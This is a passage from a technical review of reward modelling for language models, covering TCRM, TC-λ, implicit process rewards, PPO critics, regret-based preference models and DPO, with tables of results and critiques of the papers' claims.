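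Nikulkov's ordinary Llama 3.1 8B reward model ranked half-finished answers about as well as chance, and its intermediate outputs also jumped by roughly 3 points from one token to the next. A 3-point gap between two finished answers would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time.

### Two extra terms in the loss

Write $r_k$ for the network's output after the $k$-th token of an answer and $r_K$ for its output at the last token. TCRM keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the two final scores and adds, for each answer in the pair,

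$$a_{\text{LA}} \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2 \;+\; a_{\text{sm}} \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

The first term, lookahead consistency, pulls every earlier output towards the final score. The second, smoothness, pulls each output towards the next one. These are the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference losses described earlier, with the network's own final score in place of an observed reward. In the main runs the weights were 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness.

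Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which makes training treat the quantity in brackets as a constant. In the two-token example, lookahead consistency moves the output after A towards 0.3, the average of the final scores that follow A in the data. Without the stop-gradient, lookahead consistency would also move C's score down from 1 and D's up from 0, shrinking the gap that the labels set.

With fixed targets, the earlier lemmas apply, and the best output at each prefix is the expected final score over the continuations in the data. But the lemmas assume that the output at each prefix can take any value, independently of the others. In a real network all the outputs share parameters, so training the outputs at early prefixes can still make the final score less accurate. With lookahead consistency alone at a weight of 1, final accuracy fell from 92.6% to 72.8%, even with the stop-gradient.

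In the printed figures, accuracy falls faster with the stop-gradient than without it, although Nikulkov states the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 0.1, final accuracy is 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. At 0.01, the weight used in the main runs, the two versions are practically equal in accuracy, so the choice probably didn't affect the main results.

### Two earlier methods

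Nikulkov trained two closely related methods on the same data to compare them with TCRM. One is TC-λ, a loss that Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* for classifying a text before reaching its end. It gives each prefix a target that blends the true label with the network's predictions for later prefixes, much like the mixed target of a PPO critic but with cross-entropy instead of squared error. On a set of medical abstracts, models trained with TC-λ matched models about ten times larger that learned from the label alone. The team also trained a verifier for school mathematics that could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost 70% of the time after only eight tokens.

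Maystre and colleagues attribute the gain to pooling. When many sequences pass through the same state, a prediction for an earlier state can draw on all of them. They prove that this can greatly reduce the error, but only in a simple model where sequences that start in different states can later reach the same one. Once two texts differ, they never share a prefix again. If a separate number were stored for each prefix, both kinds of target would therefore give exactly the same estimate, 0.3 after A. Any gain on text must come from how the network generalises between similar prefixes, which the theory doesn't cover.

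The other relative is the implicit process reward model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the score of an answer as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is a language model trained so that this ratio predicts the labels. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so one can stop the sum at any prefix $s$ and get a score for it, which I will write as $q(s)$. Since the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to all continuations of $s$ sum to 1,

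$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\right] = \frac{\pi(s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)} \quad\text{and so}\quad q(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\right]$$

This is the soft-optimal value that Zhou and colleagues fit directly. It is an exponential average of the reward, which lies between the mean and the maximum, although the paper calls it an exact expectation. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, as in both papers, prefix A in the example would have a value of 0.94 (ignoring the per-prompt constant), close to the score of its best continuation. Its value under the data policy would be 0.3.

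The formula also holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it can't guarantee an accurate score for a prefix. A prefix's score is accurate only if the scores of all its likely continuations are, including those missing from the data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises the related objection that training constrains only the sum over a whole answer, which leaves the credit of single tokens "weakly identified". It proposes a reward model that learns the values of prefixes instead.

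### Accuracy halfway through an answer

Nikulkov trained all four kinds of model on about 90% of Skywork, a public set of 80,000 preference pairs, and tested them on the rest. The starting models were Llama 3.1 8B and six sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, for finished answers and then for the first half of each answer.

| Starting model | Finished: ordinary | Finished: TCRM | Half: ordinary | Half: TC-λ | Half: implicit | Half: TCRM |
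|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 73.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 75.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | – | 78.3 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 71.7 | 79.8 | 84.7 |

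TCRM barely reduces accuracy on finished answers and makes the half-answer scores far more useful. The 32-billion-parameter model reaches 88.9% with TCRM, up from 60.1% for its ordinary version, though the abstract describes the improvement as starting from 50%. The implicit models do better than TCRM on half answers at three of the smaller sizes. Their weakness is finished answers, where they score between 78% and 84%.

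The rows differ in batch size as well as model size. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models used half the batch size of the others, so they made about twice as many updates on the same data. The extra updates may explain some of the jump between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The lookahead term seems to account for most of the improvement. In separate runs with Llama, smoothness alone at its usual weight gave 61.1% on half answers, and lookahead alone gave 77.9%. This fits how temporal-difference targets behave in long answers, where the final score takes a long time to affect early predictions. It may also explain why TC-λ trails TCRM. Nikulkov adapted TC-λ to preference data with $\lambda$ at 0.95, which leaves little of the final score in the targets for early tokens, whereas lookahead consistency uses the full final score at every token. Maystre and colleagues had tuned $\lambda$ separately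 for each task.

Results were less uniform on RewardBench 2, an independent test of finished answers. TCRM scored higher than the ordinary model with Llama (68.1 against 67.3) and with the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but lower with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (71.1 against 72.2), so the claim that it consistently does better at larger sizes is too strong.

### Are the outputs expected rewards?

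A model can rank half-finished answers correctly even if its scores are inaccurate, so Nikulkov also measured the squared error between each intermediate output and the final score. TCRM had the smallest error of the four methods with every starting model. Predicting the expected final score minimises this error, but shrinking every score towards zero can also reduce it, without changing the rankings. Compressed scores would explain why a TCRM trained on UltraFeedback had a smaller error on the Skywork pairs (0.45) than one trained on Skywork itself (1.23), even though it ranked them less accurately.

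Three further checks compare the outputs with true conditional expectations. In the first, the intermediate outputs were too low for answers that people preferred and too high for answers they rejected, and the gap closed towards the end. An exact value function would also behave this way. In the example, the value after A is 0.3, which is too low for every answer that goes on to C and too high for every answer that goes on to D.

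In the second check, the error shrank as more of the answer became visible, as it should. It didn't reach zero, because the output often jumps at the token that ends the answer. Nikulkov suggests this happens because, until that token, the answer could still continue and add something right or wrong.

The third and most informative check is whether an output predicts the remaining error, meaning the final score minus the output. If the output is the expected final score, it can't. But the two were positively correlated, so high outputs tended to be followed by even higher final scores. The intermediate predictions are therefore too close to their average, and spreading them out would improve them. Testing preferred and rejected answers separately would, if anything, push this correlation below zero, so the failure is probably real. Nikulkov concludes that the outputs are only approximately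 conditional expectations.

### Finding the first mistake

A value function's output should fall when a solution goes wrong. When TCRM scores a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, its output drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow.

ProcessBench tests this on mathematics by measuring how well a model identifies the first wrong step in a solution, or recognises that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. For this test, Nikulkov trained a separate TCRM on mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. The implicit models were trained on the same data.

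| Model | Labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, preference data | Outcomes | 23.7 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics data | Outcomes | 44.9 |
| Best implicit model, Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 43.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Steps | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Steps, by people | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |

TCRM beats some models trained on step labels, though the best of those score much higher. The low score after training on general preferences shows that the result depends heavily on relevant data. The task may also explain part of the gap to step-labelled models, since a correct step can still belong to an approach that is likely to fail.

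The TCRM paper's abstract claims the best result among models trained only on outcomes, but Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already reported 53.0 in *FreePRM*. Their method gives every step the label of the final answer and lets the model assign some probability to a third category, neither right nor wrong, so that doubtful labels have less effect on training. The earlier score rules out TCRM's claim to the best result, but it doesn't establish that FreePRM is the better method, because FreePRM started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics.

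### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A reward model has to score answers unlike its training data. Nikulkov trained TCRM separately on each of three preference datasets and tested it on all three. Each table cell gives the accuracy on full answers, then on half answers.

| Tested on | Trained on Helpful-Harmless | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless | 72.5 / 66.1 | 62.6 / 58.0 | 56.5 / 54.5 |
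| Skywork | 73.4 / 66.5 | 92.1 / 84.6 | 83.1 / 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 72.4 / 66.7 | 75.4 / 71.1 | 81.9 / 76.1 |

Moving to another dataset lowers both figures by broadly similar amounts, so the half-answer scores don't look especially fragile. As the first row shows, even finished answers are hard to rank on Helpful-Harmless, so half-answer accuracy there never exceeds 66.1%. These tests change the prompts, answers and labels together. PPO poses a different problem for a value function, because a prefix's usual continuation can change while the prefix stays the same.

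### The PPO runs

Nikulkov then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO. The standard run used an ordinary reward model and a critic that started as a copy of it. The other runs took their reward from TCRM's final output and differed in what they did for a critic:

- The fully tuned variant starts a separate critic from TCRM and updates all of it.
- The low-rank variant keeps TCRM frozen and trains only a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) that turns it into a critic.
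- The frozen variant uses TCRM unchanged for both jobs.

During training, a separate reward model, trained on mostly different data, scored answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. By this measure, the TCRM variants performed about as well as standard PPO. The savings, measured on eight H100 processors, were as follows.

| | Standard PPO | TCRM, low-rank | TCRM, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory (GB) | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
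| Seconds per step | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |
| Of which updating the critic | 12.4 | 13.0 | 0 |

Both variants cut memory use by 27%. Only the frozen variant was faster, by 19%, almost entirely because it no longer updated a critic. Nikulkov describes the code as unoptimised, especially for the low-rank variant.

The only direct comparison of answers uses the low-rank variant. Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders. It preferred the TCRM policy's answer in 33.7% of pairs and the standard policy's in 34.3%. The rest were ties or pairs where the verdict changed with the order. The paper calls the two policies statistically equivalent, but with 1,000 pairs the uncertainty on the gap is about 5 points either way, so a difference of a few points is still possible.

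The frozen variant also ended with 26% less KL divergence from the starting model than standard PPO, at a similar validation score. Nikulkov suggests this is because a fixed critic avoids the noise of imperfect critic updates. That is plausible, since the frozen variant stayed closer to the starting model than the other TCRM variants, which had the same reward. The comparison with standard PPO is harder to interpret because both the reward model and the critic changed. A run with TCRM's reward and an ordinary critic would separate the two effects.

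Starting with usable values helps early in training. The ordinary critic needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps to let the critic catch up produced a worse policy, because those steps used up prompts without improving it. This result isn't evidence against the critic pretraining that Yuan and colleagues use in their work on PPO's collapse, because that pretraining happens before the policy's training budget begins.

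### What the frozen critic was doing

All these runs set $\lambda$ to 1, so the frozen values served only as a baseline.

Suppose training has raised the probability of C after A to 0.9. The frozen value after A is still 0.3, though the correct value is now 0.9. DVPO would credit A with 0.3 and B with 0.6, so it would favour B, the wrong token. With $\lambda$ at 1, A's credit comes from the final scores, which now average 0.9. Subtracting the frozen value of 0.45 at the prompt leaves +0.45 for A and +0.15 for B, so training favours A. The outdated value after A only adds noise to the choice between C and D.

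The experiment therefore shows that a frozen baseline was good enough for this policy, these prompts and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. It doesn't show that frozen values can replace the reward, because the score for each finished answer corrected them. Nikulkov plans to use TCRM's token-level outputs as rewards in future work. It is also unclear how much the frozen values contributed, because no run replaced them with a simple group average.

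Using one network for both jobs has an advantage over using a separate critic. The per-prompt constant that comparisons don't determine appears in the final score and, if the network is coherent, in the earlier outputs too, so subtracting the baseline cancels it even at the first step of training.

An experiment with RFPO by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a value can replace a missing final reward. They cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which left about half of each batch unfinished. For the unfinished answers, they used the frozen critic's value at the cutoff as the reward, after refitting the length correction. Averaged over training, accuracy on two sets of competition problems was 47.6%, compared with 46.6% for PPO with the checker under the same limit, and the run took 264 GPU-hours instead of 327. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens reached 48.3% but took 388 GPU-hours.

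## Fourth view: preferences already express values, not rewards

In the fourth view, comparisons reflect advantages, meaning how good each choice was relative to the best one available, so a model trained on preferences has already learned those advantages. The other three views assume that comparisons show which answers earn more reward.

Two independent arguments support this view. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge decisions, so their preferences already take the future into account. Rafailov and colleagues argue from the training objective that a policy fitted to preferences stores advantages in its token probabilities. Both papers define advantages relative to an optimal policy, whereas the critics and value models described so far estimate values under the current policy or the policy that generated the data.

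That difference can reverse a ranking. In the two-token example, the best policy writes A then C and earns a reward of 1. Starting with A therefore loses no reward, while starting with B loses 0.4, even though B had the higher advantage under the data policy.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The video clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to contractors could begin anywhere in a task and stop before it ended. The usual preference model adds up the rewards inside such a segment, which gives its partial return, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals. For two segments $z_1$ and $z_2$,

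$$P(z_1 \succ z_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{z_1} r - \sum_{z_2} r\Big)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning the amount by which the choices in a segment fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(z) = \sum_{t}\big[V^{\text{opt}}(s_t) - Q^{\text{opt}}(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^{\text{opt}}(s_t,a_t)$$

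$$P(z_1 \succ z_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(z_2) - \text{regret}(z_1)\big)$$

Here "opt" marks values under the best possible policy, with no KL penalty. A segment made up entirely of best choices has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes it positive. If every action has a certain result, the sum simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(z) = V^{\text{opt}}(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_z r + V^{\text{opt}}(\text{end})\Big]$$

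so regret depends on where the segment begins and ends as well as on the reward collected along the way.

Their main example is a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments, the first heading toward the goal and the second away from it, each last two steps. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But each step away from the goal wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the second segment has a regret of 4, while the first has a regret of 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first segment $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%, of the time.

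The models differ most when rewards come late. In chess, nearly all segments from the middle of a game have the same partial return, however well the players move. Unfinished answers from a language model are similar, since every token but the last has a reward of zero. The partial-return model predicts no preference between the openings A and B, while the regret model predicts a 60% preference for A.

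The partial return and regret models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision, and the regret model scores it as one.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons of every pair of segments are enough to recover the best policies. Segments with no regret rank above all others, and together they identify the best actions in every state. Comparisons based on partial return can lack this information. If the reward for each step in the grid were 1 instead of −1, any two segments of equal length would compare as before, but the best policy would never reach the goal.

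### What people did in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a grid in a game. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep cost 50, and ordinary moves cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After the team removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 workers remained.

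They tested each model on held-out choices, and its loss was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path the worker picked. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave the worker's choice a typical (geometric mean) probability of 54% and 57%. The regret model is clearly better, but it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained.

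A second analysis held the difference in partial return fixed. Workers still tended to choose the path that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This supports the more basic claim that people consider more than the rewards collected within a segment.

Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the workers' choices and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 or more preferences, both the regret and partial-return models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. The team had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that batch the model did worse than random driving.

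The study has limits that matter for language models. Its workers knew the rewards and could easily spot bad driving, whereas a labeller comparing two medical answers may not know what the best answer is. The van's movements also involved no chance, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that regret in such a task can't be distinguished from the change in expected return, which is the reward collected plus the improvement in position. The workers may therefore have been judging where each path left the van rather than the quality of the driver's decisions.

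### Changing what people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a developer can influence which preference model people follow. In one experiment, the interface displayed each path's partial return or regret. In another, people learned to calculate either partial return or regret before comparing paths. A third changed only the question, replacing the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with one that asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

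The first experiment had 39 to 43 people per group, and the others had 9 or 10. The last column of the table shows how the team read the performance curves, without a significance test.

| Intervention | Target model | Did preferences move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, same game | Partial return | Yes | No |
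| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Training people to calculate regret didn't carry over to a new game, probably because the calculation tired them out. There was also less room for improvement. Even without training, people's choices in the new game fitted the regret model better than the trained group's choices fitted the partial-return model.

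A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that regret and the change in expected return were no longer the same. One group was asked which path they would prefer to start with. This question was intended to favour the change in expected return, but it moved the group's choices significantly towards regret.

These results support regret as a model of how people state preferences by default in these games. They also weaken the general claim that preferences are advantages, since a few words in the question can change what the labels measure. A developer may be able to get the kind of labels they want by rewording the question, but has to check that the change worked.

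### Using an advantage as a reward

Suppose people do judge by regret, and a developer fits a reward function to their choices in the usual way. Minimizing the loss fits a function of each step whose sums explain the choices, and with these preferences that function is $A^{\text{opt}}$. Knox and colleagues (2023) work out what happens if the developer then treats $A^{\text{opt}}$ as a reward.

If the fit is exact, the best policies stay the same. In any state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. A policy's total reward therefore can't exceed 0, and it equals 0 only if the policy takes a best action at every step. In the two-token example, the token rewards would be 0 for A, −0.4 for B, 0 for C after A, and −1 for D, so only A followed by C would reach a total of 0.

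The discount factor no longer matters either, because the best policy has no future reward to discount. Most of the work of reinforcement learning becomes unnecessary, since the agent can take the action with the highest advantage in each state without looking ahead. This is an extreme form of reward shaping.

A fitted advantage contains errors, though, and these can do damage when the agent can return to an earlier state. In the grid where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the fitted values are both 1.5 too high, segments of equal length compare as before, so the data fit these values equally well. But a step forward now earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5, so each round trip earns 1. An agent that maximises the total will go back and forth forever and never reach the goal. An agent that takes the action with the highest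 advantage at each step will still go straight there, because 1.5 is more than −0.5.

If every loop instead has a negative total, the reward-maximising agent will always try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues reduce the problem by letting segments extend past the end of a task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gives the fitted numbers a fixed reference point and moves the best advantage in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0.

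They tested both uses of the fitted advantage in 90 small grids, with simulated preferences that followed the regret model. The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better. In a separate test, an agent learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward. The mistake is usually harmless in these grids, which may help explain why reward learning works well even if people don't judge by partial return. Because the preferences were simulated, the experiments can't show whether people judge that way.

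### Where the two models agree

When people compare complete answers to the same prompt, the regret and partial-return models make identical predictions. Appending a token has a certain result, so the simplified formula for regret applies. Both answers start from the same prompt, so $V^{\text{opt}}(\text{start})$ cancels. Both have finished, so $V^{\text{opt}}(\text{end})$ is 0. What remains is

$$\text{regret}(z_2) - \text{regret}(z_1) = \sum_{z_1} r - \sum_{z_2} r$$

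In the two-token example, the total advantages are 0 for A then C, −1 for A then D, and −0.4 for B. These are the original rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 with 1 subtracted from each, and comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward. Whether people judge by reward or by advantage therefore makes no difference to a reward model trained on single exchanges. Both Knox papers note this special case, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that it covers most preference training of language models.

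It doesn't cover a conversation with several turns, where the action is a whole reply, the next state depends on what the user says, and labellers compare replies before the conversation has ended. Suppose one reply guesses what the user wants and another asks a clarifying question. The question may be worth little on its own but lead to a much better conversation. A labeller who judges by partial return would prefer the guess, and one who judges by regret might prefer the question.

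Knox and colleagues use this to reinterpret how developers trained ChatGPT and Sparrow, a dialogue model from DeepMind. The developers fitted a score to comparisons of single replies, then trained the policy to maximise the score of each reply without considering later turns. The code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or as an optimal advantage, but only the second interpretation justifies ignoring later turns, because an optimal advantage already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

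The choice matters if a developer wants to optimise a whole conversation. Comparisons of replies to the same message only determine the differences between their scores, so every reply might score 2 points too high. Adding up the scores would then reward the policy for prolonging the conversation, much as the agent in the grid is rewarded for going back and forth.

Under the regret interpretation, labellers would have to foresee how the conversation would go if the assistant replied as well as possible from then on, which is difficult. A labeller who expects the assistant to mishandle the user's clarification could reasonably prefer the guess. That judgement would reflect the value under the assistant's actual policy, which a critic estimates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related model, bootstrapped return, that doesn't assume an optimal continuation, but they leave it to future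 work. Their evidence and that of the 2022 study come from people comparing paths in grid games, so how people judge replies within a conversation remains uncertain.

### The value of a prefix under the best KL-penalised policy

The second argument for this view is about the policy, so it doesn't depend on how people judge segments. It uses the soft-optimal value $V^*(s)$, which is the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy can get from prefix $s$ onwards.

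Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the soft-optimal value after appending token $a$, or the reward if that token ends the answer. At $s$, the policy chooses its next-token probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Define $Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$. Rearranging the logarithms turns the expression into

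$$\beta\log Z(s) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,\cdot)/\beta}}{Z(s)}\right)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy and its value are

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta} \qquad V^*(s) = \beta\log Z(s)$$

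For text, $Q^*(s,a)$ is simply the value of the next prefix, so the second equation becomes

$$e^{V^*(s_t)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{V^*(s_{t+1})/\beta}\mid s_t\right]$$

The exponentiated value of a prefix is the reference policy's average of the same quantity one token later. Applying this repeatedly until the answer ends gives the closed form used earlier:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

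The derivation requires each action to have only one possible result. If a user's unpredictable reply followed an action, $Q^*$ would be an average over possible replies. That average would be inside the exponential, so the repeated steps would no longer combine into a single average.

In the two-token example, $\beta$ determines both the values and the best policy.

| $\beta$ | Value after A | Value after B | Best policy's probability of A | Its probability of C after A |
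|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When $\beta$ is very large, the policy stays close to the reference, and the soft-optimal value approaches the ordinary value under the reference policy. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the penalty for departing from the reference almost disappears, and the soft-optimal value approaches the $V^{\text{opt}}$ of the regret model. The values that critics estimate at the start of training and the values in Knox and colleagues' argument are therefore the two limits of the soft-optimal value.

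### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used these results to train a policy on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, treats the whole answer as one action, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer. DPO avoids this by solving for the reward:

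$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the soft-optimal value of the prompt, which is the same for every answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

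This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio as the score. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the rejected answer currently has the higher score. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO training needs only the policy and a frozen reference model, and it doesn't sample answers from the policy. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

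The DPO paper also proves that using a log-probability ratio as the score excludes no preferences that a Bradley-Terry model could express. Any reward function differs from some such ratio only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, DPO and the standard pipeline therefore have the same solution.

### Log-probability ratios as advantages

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues repeat the derivation one token at a time. Taking the logarithm of the best policy's formula gives

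$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is an advantage measured with soft-optimal values, so each token's log-probability ratio in a perfectly trained DPO model is that token's advantage. The next table shows this for the two-token example with $\beta = 0.2$.

| Token | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Soft-optimal advantage | Advantage under the data policy |
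|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.07 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| C after A | 0.30 | 0.98 | +0.24 | +0.70 |
| D after A | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.76 | −0.30 |

A now has a positive advantage because the best policy will almost always follow it with C. For the same reason, C's advantage is smaller than before and D's is much lower. The advantages total 0.30 for A then C and −0.10 for B, a difference of 0.4, as the labels require.

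DPO assigns a definite number to every token, even though comparisons of complete answers fix only the totals. The form of the model determines how each total is divided. The probabilities of the next token must sum to 1 at every prefix, and once all the totals are right, only one division among the tokens satisfies that condition. This division follows from the mathematics of the best policy and is not evidence of how people would have divided the credit.

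To test whether a trained model behaves this way, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation comparisons. They then inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors. This is promising because the model was trained only on labels for whole summaries, but the evidence is a few examples with no measured accuracy.

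Rafailov and colleagues also tested the scores through search. If log-probabilities contain advantages, searching for the most probable answer should find a high-value one. Beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable. Keeping five raised the win rate against reference summaries by 10 to 15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. They interpret this as overoptimisation of the learned score.

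The token-level reading also helps explain why DPO often makes the chosen answers less likely. Averaged over the reference policy's own tokens, the log-probability ratio equals minus a KL divergence, so it must fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In the two-token example with $\beta$ at 0.2, the average total falls from 0 to −0.25. Developers often train the reference policy on the chosen answers, which makes those answers typical of it, so their average likelihood must fall. The lost probability goes to other answers, including some that nobody labelled.

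### How far the implicit scores generalise

Ratios equal advantages for the best policy, but a trained DPO model only approximates that policy. Suppose labellers in the two-token example compared only A then C with B. The loss then fixes a gap of 0.4 between their scores but does not constrain the score of A then D. A policy can fit these labels perfectly whether it never writes A then D or writes it 90% of the time. In the second case, D after A has a higher score than C, although D earns no reward.

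A separate reward model would also have to estimate a score for A then D. The two methods may give different estimates because a reward model outputs the score directly, while DPO encodes it in the probabilities of all its tokens. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. In *From r to Q* they again describe the choice between the two as a largely empirical question, though they note that DPO models ranked answers well on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models.

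In Nikulkov's newer comparison, described under the third view, implicit reward models, which use the same log-ratio score, ranked finished answers less well than ordinary reward models but half-finished ones far better. Training a model in the log-ratio form therefore seems to teach it something useful about prefixes. Because the test pairs came from the training dataset, the test is much more informative about new answers of a familiar kind than about the unfamiliar answers a policy may write after long training.

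### Combining the two arguments

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) joins the regret model of people to the link between advantages and probabilities. The regret model explains choices by sums of advantages, and an optimal policy's log-probabilities reveal those advantages. One can therefore write the predicted choice directly in terms of the policy. For a policy that gets a bonus for randomness instead of a penalty for leaving a reference, the advantage is $\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, and the regret model becomes

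$$P(z_1 \succ z_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{z_1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \beta\sum_{z_2}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

Training adjusts $\pi$ until these probabilities match the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this removes the main practical difficulty of the regret model, the need to re-estimate the optimal values every time the learned reward changes.

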